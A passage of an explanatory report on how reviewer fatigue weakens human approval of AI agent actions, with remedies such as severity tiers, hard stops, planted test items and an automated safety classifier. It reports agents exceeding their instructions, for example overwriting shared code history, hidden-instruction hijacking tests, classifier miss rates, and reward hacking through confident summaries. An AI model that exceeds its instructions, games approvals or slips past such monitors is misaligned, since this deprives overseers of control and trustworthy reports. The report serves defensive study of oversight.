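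| Reviews before reliability falls | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through if the guard always asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These rates are far above the 5% in the worked example because far more of the listed actions are dangerous. Turan counted 83 of the 125 as dangerous, or 66%, compared with 1% in the example. A guard that asked about only 5% of this list would send the reviewer just six actions. The best escalation rate therefore depends on how common dangerous actions are, so a company can't simply copy the simulation's 64%.

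The word "dangerous" is also broad in the simulation, covering 31 forbidden actions and 52 that only need someone's approval, such as installing a software package. A careful reviewer might well approve many of these 52, but the simulation treats letting them through as a failure.

One person, Turan, assigned the labels, and other people might have labeled some actions differently. To estimate how much reviewers disagree, Turan had a language model label the list in the role of three different reviewers. The cautious one called 45 actions safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. Agreement among the three, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.52. These differences come from one model told to be more or less cautious, so they are weaker evidence than disagreement between real developers would be.

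The order of the list may also have affected the results. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 who saw all 125 actions would let through about 52% of the dangerous ones if they were spread evenly. The simulated reviewer let through 57%, which suggests that the dangerous actions came somewhat late in the list, when the reviewer was already tired.

The biggest limitation is that no person took part. Turan acknowledges this and describes the decline in safety at high escalation rates as a direct consequence of the assumed fatigue curve. The simulation shows that a guard's designers can arrive at the wrong policy if they assume the reviewer never tires, but it provides no evidence that real reviewers follow this curve.

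### Choosing which cases to pass on

A single risk score is a crude way to choose queries, because it doesn't measure whether the human would do better than the machine. Learning to defer is meant to account for how well each would do. It developed from rejection learning, in which a classifier declines to decide any case where its confidence is too low. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) traces rejection learning to work by C. K. Chow in 1970.

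Take a blurry X-ray on which a classifier has a 70% chance of being right and a radiologist only 60%. A rejection rule that demands 80% confidence sends the image to the radiologist, which wastes a query and probably makes the answer worse. Learning to defer keeps the image with the classifier. During training, the system tries to minimise the expected number of errors:

E[*g*(*x*) × 1(classifier wrong) + (1 − *g*(*x*)) × 1(human wrong)]

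Here *g*(*x*) is the probability that the classifier decides case *x*, and 1(…) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. An error count is hard to optimise directly because it changes in whole-number steps, so researchers train the system on a smoother substitute.

Some versions train the classifier and the gate together, so that the classifier can specialise in the cases it will keep. Alves and colleagues advise against this in practice because the classifier would be weakest on the cases meant for people, yet would have to decide them whenever those people were unavailable. Much the same problem arises when reviewers are tired.

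If one expert is better than everyone else on every case, ordinary learning to defer sends that expert everything. Alves and colleagues address this with a system called DeCCaF, which adds a limit on each person's workload. It works in three steps:

1. A classifier estimates the probability that its own answer to each case is right.
2. A second model, trained on past decisions, estimates the probability that each expert would be right. It needs only one expert's answer per past case, which is usually all a company has.
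3. An optimiser looks at a whole batch, such as a day's cases, and assigns them so that the total expected number of correct answers is as high as possible without exceeding anyone's limit.

In the third step, the system compares cases with each other. Suppose a reviewer has time for one more case. On case A, the classifier has a 90% chance of being right and the reviewer 95%. On case B, the figures are 55% and 80%. The reviewer is better at both, but the optimiser assigns case B because the reviewer adds 25 percentage points there and only 5 on case A. Before training, the designers can also give costly mistakes more weight, so that a missed fraud counts for more than a false alarm.

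Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on applications for bank accounts, about 1% of which were fraudulent. They simulated teams of nine fraud analysts in six scenarios with different costs and numbers of alerts. The system reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average and did significantly better than the main competing method in five of the six scenarios. In the sixth, it did no better than assigning cases at random, because the model that predicts when an analyst will be right was unreliable and gave the optimiser little useful information for assigning cases.

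DeCCaF treats capacity as a fixed limit. It models an analyst with a limit of 50 cases as equally reliable on the first and the 50th, and assigns no more after that. This limits the load, but someone still has to choose between a limit of 50 and one of 200, and that choice depends on how reliability changes over the day. The system may also give its best analysts the hardest cases. Alves and colleagues warn that this could make those analysts look worse in their evaluations. Hard cases may also tire them faster.

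Zhang and colleagues model the decline in the expert's answers in their system, FALCON. It counts the cases the expert has judged and uses both that count and the current case to decide who answers. Each case sent to the expert raises the count by one, so the system has to account for how a query now will affect the expert's later answers.

For example, if the expert has a 90% chance of being right on the next image and the classifier has an 88% chance, passing the image to the expert gains two percentage points. But if the extra work lowers the expert's accuracy by half a point on each of ten later images, the total loss is five points, so the classifier should keep the image. A gate that considers one case at a time can't account for that later loss.

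FALCON learns its policy by trial and error on simulated working days. The designers set a lower and an upper limit on the share of cases that go to the expert, and training penalises FALCON for going outside them. FALCON therefore mainly learns which cases to pass on, and the designers have to choose how many by running it with different limits and comparing the results.

Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four earlier methods on sets of images. These are the results for pictures of everyday objects when each method had trained on the relevant fatigue pattern. The scores summarise accuracy over every possible split of the work, from all human to all AI:

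| Simulated expert | FALCON | Best earlier method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays above 80% accuracy | 79.6 | 78.8 | 0.8 |
| Tires at a normal rate | 76.9 | 73.1 | 3.8 |
| Tires rapidly | 72.4 | 67.4 | 5.0 |

The advantage comes mostly from knowing when to stop asking the expert. The classifier was right on 65% of these pictures, while the rapidly tiring expert's accuracy fell from above 90% to below 50% over the first 80, so the classifier eventually became more accurate than the expert. When the expert hardly tired, sharing the work was no better than leaving it all to one of them.

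The simulation used a fairly simple model of fatigue. A tired expert was as likely to get an easy picture wrong as a hard one, every picture was equally tiring, and no expert recovered until the next day. In one test, Zhang and colleagues used a published curve for radiologists, whose share of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms. FALCON still did better than the other methods, but the experts in that test were also simulated.

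An agent's permission prompts also differ from image classification in what happens when the system stops asking. FALCON has a classifier that answers in the person's place, whereas a coding agent that stops asking usually runs the action unless an automatic check can block it. Asking a tired person is a bad option, but it may still be better than no check.

### When the system learns from the answers

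If the system learns from its reviewer, a careless "yes" may not only let one action through but also become a rule for similar cases. Turan proposes a guard that learns from its log of past decisions. It would adjust its thresholds according to what the reviewer always approves or always blocks. A model would also suggest new rules, which someone would have to test before use. But constant approvals look the same in the log whether the actions were safe or the reviewer had stopped reading.

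If a guard stops asking about a type of action after ten approvals in a row, a reviewer who misses more dangerous actions is more likely to trigger that rule. Suppose that one in five actions of this type is dangerous, and that the reviewer approves all the harmless ones. A reviewer who catches 80% of the dangerous ones refuses 16% of all requests, so the chance of ten straight approvals is 0.84¹⁰, or about 17%. With a catch rate of 20%, the chance is 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%. Once the guard stops asking, the next 100 actions of this type run without review, and about 20 of them will be dangerous.

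A mistaken "no" is easier to notice than a mistaken "yes", because it holds up work and gives the user a reason to complain. After a mistaken "yes", the system stops asking the questions that might have revealed the error, and a company could take the fall in queries as a sign that its system has learned what is safe.

KWIK learning strictly limits the number of questions, but one wrong answer can still make the learner discard the correct hypothesis for good. A reviewer who is right 99% of the time has only a 67% chance of answering 40 questions without a mistake, and at 95% accuracy the chance falls to 13%. The agent in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* aims to be nearly as safe as its mentor, so if the mentor became careless, the agent could meet that standard and still be dangerous.

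A program that imitates human interventions can also copy lapses of attention. The person in the experiment by Saunders and colleagues watched for four hours, and laboratory studies suggest that people begin to miss signals within the first half hour. If that person had overlooked some catastrophic moves, the program would have learned from them as examples of safe play. Any such lapses evidently did no damage in the simple games, where the method prevented every catastrophe, but reviewers are more likely to overlook subtler dangers.

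Poor answers can also enter training. Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which developers train agents on tired people's approvals. Suppose alert reviewers approve 95% of good plans and 20% of bad ones, a gap of 75 percentage points, while tired reviewers approve 98% of good plans and 95% of bad ones, a gap of only three points. Suppose also that a confident summary raises approval by four points, whatever the quality of the plan. That effect is small compared with the gap for alert reviewers, but it exceeds the gap for tired ones, so training on their approvals would do more to make summaries confident than to make plans good.

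Mitchell and colleagues call this reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a measure without achieving what the measure stands for, and note that it can happen without the developer intending it. How strong the effect is in practice is unknown, since it depends on how much weight a developer gives to approvals compared with other signals, such as whether the finished code passes its tests.

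## Ways to keep human answers reliable

Careless approvals do damage both when an agent acts on them and when a system learns from them. Hospitals, airports and software companies have tried remedies for each cause of the decline in human answers. The trials vary widely in quality, and many measure only whether people changed their answers, not whether the new answers were right.

### Severity tiers

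Prescribing software can sort its warnings by severity. The software in the Boston practices blocked the most dangerous drug pairs and didn't interrupt prescribers for the mildest.

*Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals, only one of which sorted its drug interaction alerts into tiers by severity. Clinicians at the hospital with tiers accepted 100% of the most severe warnings, compared with 34% at the other, according to a summary in *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*. But that hospital's software didn't let clinicians override the most severe warnings, so the 100% doesn't show that anyone read them more carefully.

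Knight, Maygers and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, studied a simpler change at a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore. In January 2014, the hospital turned off interaction warnings of intermediate severity and kept the severe ones. Over the next five months, the share of medication orders that set off a warning fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, or about 150 fewer interrupted orders a day. The hospital hoped that staff would pay more attention to the warnings that were left. These are the results for orders that set off exactly one warning:

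| Type of warning | Number before | Accepted before | Number after | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 19,217 | 2.1% | 4,461 | 3.9% |
| Duplicate drug | 18,544 | 7.7% | 23,290 | 7.7% |
| Drug allergy | 2,274 | 21.4% | 2,199 | 17.9% |

The acceptance rate for interaction warnings nearly doubled, but this could have happened even if clinicians' behaviour stayed the same. They accepted 398 warnings before the change and 175 after it. If the earlier period had the same number of severe warnings, and clinicians accepted 175 of those too, they would have accepted the other 223 from about 14,800 intermediate warnings, or 1.5%. Removing warnings that clinicians almost never accept raises the overall rate, even if they read the remaining ones no more carefully.

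Acceptance of the other types didn't improve, which suggests that removing trivial warnings doesn't quickly restore attention to important ones. The alarm reduction at Harlem Hospital didn't speed up responses either. Tiers still save a lot of time, but they occasionally remove a useful warning, and Knight and colleagues couldn't tell how many of the 223 had mattered.

### Asking about plans and skipping what can be undone

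A coding agent can ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each command. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands, but approving a plan protects them only if the agent follows it.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows all the changes together. Suppose an agent edits 12 files to update a payment form. Each edit may look harmless on its own, but a user who sees them together can notice that the form no longer checks the amount. Because the review comes after the changes are made, it suits only work that the user can undo.

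If a mistake is easy to undo, the agent may not need to ask. Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with an automated check, but the agent can edit files inside the project without any check. Anthropic reasons that users can review these edits through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files.

Letting an agent make reversible changes without asking can also make its remaining queries more informative. Suppose 80 of an agent's 100 daily requests concern reversible changes, and the only dangerous request is among the other 20. If the agent stops asking about the 80, the reviewer has 80% fewer requests to check, and the share that are dangerous rises from 1% to 5%.

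An action that is reversible in one situation may be permanent in another. The command `git reset --hard` returns a project to its last saved version, which is harmless unless the user has unsaved work to lose. Anthropic reports that the automated check now looks for unsaved work before the agent runs such a command.

Another way to contain an agent's mistakes is to run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach. The main drawback is upkeep, since the user has to configure each new capability, and a task that needs the internet or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. If the sandbox has internet access, the data inside it can leak, and the sandbox can't undo that.

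### Hard stops

*Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) defines a hard stop as an alert that either prevents an action altogether or allows it only if a third party overrides the alert.

In *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe a randomised trial that they and their colleagues published in 2010. It tested a nearly hard stop for the combination of warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients taking warfarin. Nearly 2,000 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals took part. Half continued with the usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned to warn them about the combination.

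For the other half, the software refused the order (a "hard stop"). A clinician could get around this by calling the pharmacy or stating that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. The researchers counted a response as correct if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded correctly to 57% of the 194 hard stops, compared with 13.5% of the 148 equivalent orders in the control group.

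The unadjusted probability that clinicians would reorder roughly halved, from 86.5% to 43%. This is a large effect, but smaller than the brief's phrase "88% less likely" implies. The 88% appears to be the reduction in the odds of reordering.

The hospital's ethics board had at first doubted whether it was ethical to deny the control group such a promising alert. It later ended the trial early because four patients in the hard-stop group had not received drugs they needed:

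- One waited three days for the antibiotic.
- A critically ill patient never got the antibiotic to prevent infection.
- Two went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days.

The records of the patients whose treatment was delayed showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. But the alerts involved only 52 patients, so about one in 13 had a treatment problem. Strom and Schinnar say it's unclear whether the benefits outweighed these harms, because nobody had reviewed how many patients who received both drugs later bled.

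Even this alert seemed to become less effective over time. The share of correct responses was highest in the first three months and then fell steadily, though the two groups still differed at the end. According to TechTarget, one study in the review by Powers and colleagues suggested that clinicians accepted hard stops because they were rare. Clinicians might be less accepting at a hospital that used them for hundreds of drug pairs.

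Claude Code's auto mode has a similar hard stop for sending code or passwords outside the user's organisation. The automated check should never approve such a transfer, so a user who wants to make one must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Either option takes a developer a few seconds, so a mistaken hard stop does much less harm here than it did to the patients in Philadelphia.

### Warnings that change their appearance

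Designers can counter habituation by varying a warning's colour, layout or wording. In the best test of this, a three-week field experiment by Vance and colleagues, users' attention to permission warnings declined much more slowly when the warnings kept changing.

Varying the prompts stops people from recognising a harmless warning at a glance. If a developer gets 200 prompts a day and each takes four seconds longer to read, that adds about 13 minutes a day, nearly all of it spent on safe commands. It therefore makes more sense to vary only higher-risk prompts.

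Mitchell and colleagues suggest making people think before they approve. A reviewer might have to record a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" These proposals are based on research with other kinds of software. Early evidence suggests users dislike systems that reduce their reliance on AI. People might also get used to the questions and start typing the same answer every time.

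### Test items hidden in the queue

Because real threats are rare, many airports use threat image projection, which adds a stored picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. If the screener spots it, the software immediately reveals that it was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that the method makes threat images more common and gives screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get. The airport can also measure each screener's catch rate, because it knows which images it inserted.

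*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tested the principle with 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 25 of 250 ordinary displays, or 10%. In one version, the researchers added 50 test displays that all contained a T and were followed by feedback, raising the overall share of displays with a T to 25%. The students then found significantly more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. Their false-alarm rate stayed below about 2%, so they hadn't just become more willing to report a T.

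A further experiment suggested that the benefit came from making the Ts seem more common, and that feedback wasn't essential. In another, people looked for both Ts and Os, and the test items mainly helped them find whichever letter appeared more often in those items. Eye tracking indicated that people looked more readily at shapes resembling the test items. At a software company, fake deletion commands might therefore make reviewers better at spotting deletions without helping them notice a stolen password.

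Several simpler remedies have failed in similar laboratory tasks. Forcing people to wait before they answered didn't eliminate the low-prevalence effect. Showing them which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at or splitting the picture in half didn't help either. A permission prompt that disables its "approve" button for three seconds may therefore achieve little. Results are mixed on whether a second searcher helps.

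A company could test its developers by planting dangerous commands that never run, as Anthropic did with its paid testers. Suppose a developer's 1,000 requests include 10 dangerous ones, and the company adds 50 tests. The share of requests that look dangerous rises from 1% to 5.7%, but five in every six of those are tests. This does little harm if the developer rejects them all. It becomes a problem if the tests are easy to recognise, because the developer might catch every test and still miss the real dangers.

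Test items take time to answer and are a form of workplace surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the results to judge staff performance, and that a measure can lose its value once it becomes a target. They suggest using missed tests to decide when someone needs a break, a different task or more training.

### Breaks and rotation

Employers can limit how long each person works at a stretch by enforcing breaks, rotating people between tasks, or dividing a long watch among several reviewers. Breaks have worked well for pure watchkeeping. In Mackworth's experiments, observers who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest avoided the usual decline in performance.

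The evidence that breaks help is weaker for people who make one decision after another. A break made no clear difference to the Swedish advice-line nurses' ratings, but the nurses may have had little fatigue to begin with. A night without security warnings only partly restored people's attention to them.

Under the fatigue curve that Turan assumed, a reviewer who answers 100 queries in a row would be right 56% of the time on average. If a break after the 50th query restored the reviewer completely, the average would rise to 87%. With nine dangerous actions among the 100, the reviewer would then catch 7.8 on average instead of 5.0. Two reviewers with 50 queries each would do equally well.

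Breaks and changes of reviewer both take up working time. Changing reviewers also requires a handover, and the new reviewer may not know what the agent has been doing for the past two hours. Breaks don't help with habits that people bring to work each morning.

### Letting a machine answer

If people answer badly because there are too many queries, a machine can answer most of them. Claude Code's auto mode works in four steps, as Anthropic described it in March 2026:

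1. Fixed rules allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, and edits inside the project.
2. A classifier, itself a language model, examines every other action and gives a quick yes-or-no answer on whether to block it. Its instructions tell it to block in case of doubt.
3. If the answer is to block, the model examines the action again, this time reasoning step by step before it decides.
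4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive one can't influence the decision. A human reviewer usually sees the explanation, and may approve a command because the explanation sounds sensible.

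The company tested the system on ordinary commands from its own staff, on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and on artificial attempts to leak data:

| | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real dangerous actions missed (of 52) | Artificial leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check lets more of the dangerous actions through, but without it most blocks would be mistakes. Suppose 1,000 actions reach the classifier and 10 of them are dangerous. The quick check alone would block about nine dangerous actions and 84 harmless ones, giving a positive predictive value (the share of blocks that are correct) of 10%. Both checks together would block about eight dangerous actions and four harmless ones, raising the value to 68%.

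The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from few cases, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The test therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may be more likely to miss those too.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent overwrites the project's shared history. The classifier treats the request as permission, even though it doesn't mention overwriting anything.

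### People and classifier on the same commands

In the August 2026 study, in which testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Its block rate also stayed level however long the session lasted. The numbers that Anthropic published are enough to work out how the two sets of decisions overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
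| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or 5%. If a tester had reviewed everything the classifier allowed, the combined catch rate would have risen from 89.0% to only 89.6%. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder than average for people too, so adding human review after the classifier helps less than the reviewers' own catch rate suggests.

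The commands in August were clearly dangerous by design, whereas the danger of those in March often depended on what the user had meant. The 89% therefore doesn't mean that the classifier had improved since March, when it missed 17% of real cases.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval.

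This is weaker evidence than the tester study because users chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for different work. The comparison also doesn't account for how often each kind of session gets flagged, and Anthropic doesn't give those rates. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, for example, they would find serious unrequested harm in about 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and about 7.2 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, which reverses the order.

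Outside companies also tested the system. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never seen some of these attacks, so the improvement didn't come only from memorising examples.

Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tried to hijack agents with hidden instructions and never succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against those models without the classifier, so there were almost no successful attacks for it to prevent.

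### What remains for people

People can help where the classifier typically errs, since only the user knows what "clean up the PR" was supposed to include. Instead of showing a command, an agent could ask, "Do you want me to overwrite the shared history?", which the user can answer without being able to read the command. People also decide which servers and accounts the classifier should trust, and which actions it must always block.

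Somebody also has to check the classifier, and checking a random sample of its decisions is inefficient. In the example with 10 dangerous actions in 1,000, the classifier allows nearly 990 actions, of which about 1.7 are dangerous. A person who examined 100 of the allowed actions would have only a 16% chance of seeing a dangerous one, and might miss it because such actions are so rare. Test items work better here too, since engineers can give the classifier known dangerous commands after every update and count the misses. Most of the evidence published so far comes from Anthropic or from firms working with it.

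Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on, even though its own study found that people stop few dangerous commands. The recommendation makes sense if these reviews, unlike routine approvals, involve a few important decisions, enough time for each, and a reviewer who understands the system. It does little good if the user approves production changes as quickly as everything else. In March, the company acknowledged that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who already reviewed every action carefully.

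### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
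- interpret the system's output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- intervene or stop the system

For some systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

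Article 14 names automation bias, which most rules on oversight don't, but it sets no minimum catch rate and no limit on queries per reviewer. A regulator could still demand evidence on both, because the article requires oversight to be effective.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that these policies can do harm. He examined 41 of them and found that they assumed people could oversee algorithms, although the evidence suggested that people mostly couldn't. Requiring a human reviewer then makes a faulty system look safe enough to use. It also lets the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility, because they can blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit the justification and evidence to public review before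 adopting the algorithm.

Organisations could measure how well their human checkpoints work and staff them properly. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, a technology chief at the database company MongoDB, argues that banks should find out where human review catches real problems and where it only adds delay. Proper staffing is expensive, though. Pan cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70–75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent. At that share, doubling the number of reviewers would raise those costs by at least 70%.

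Green and Pan both want evidence, but they differ over what should happen when a checkpoint rarely changes anything. Pan says that a bank may still need it for audit or accountability. Green would probably see this as the problem he describes if reviewers are accountable for errors they had no realistic chance of catching. Testing reviewers answers his objection only if the organisation is prepared to withdraw a system when its reviewers fail.

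### How many test items are enough

Suppose a company wants to know whether its reviewers' catch rate falls from 80% early in a session to 60% after 50 prompts. The number of test items it needs in each period is roughly

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two catch rates and *p̄* is their average. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a real one. With 0.8 and 0.6, this gives

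*n* = [1.96 × 0.648 + 0.84 × 0.632]² / 0.04 ≈ 81.1,

so the company needs 82 items early and 82 late, or 164 in total. The number depends heavily on the size of the fall:

| Fall in catch rate | Test items in each period |
|---|---|
| 80% to 70% | about 290 |
| 80% to 60% | 82 |
| 80% to 40% | 23 |

At five test items a day, one reviewer would need 33 working days to finish all 164. Ten reviewers could finish in four days, but each should get as many early items as late ones, to avoid the selection problem in Anthropic's tester study. The formula also treats every answer as independent, so the result could be less certain if answers from the same reviewer tend to be alike.

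A company that already knows its normal catch rate is 80% can run a smaller check. It gives a reviewer 40 test items late in the day and investigates if the reviewer catches 27 or fewer. A reviewer whose catch rate has dropped to 60% will fail this check 87% of the time, while one still at 80% will fail about 4% of the time. If the company checks ten reviewers who are all still at 80%, there is about a 36% chance that at least one will fail, so it should repeat the check before drawing conclusions about anyone.
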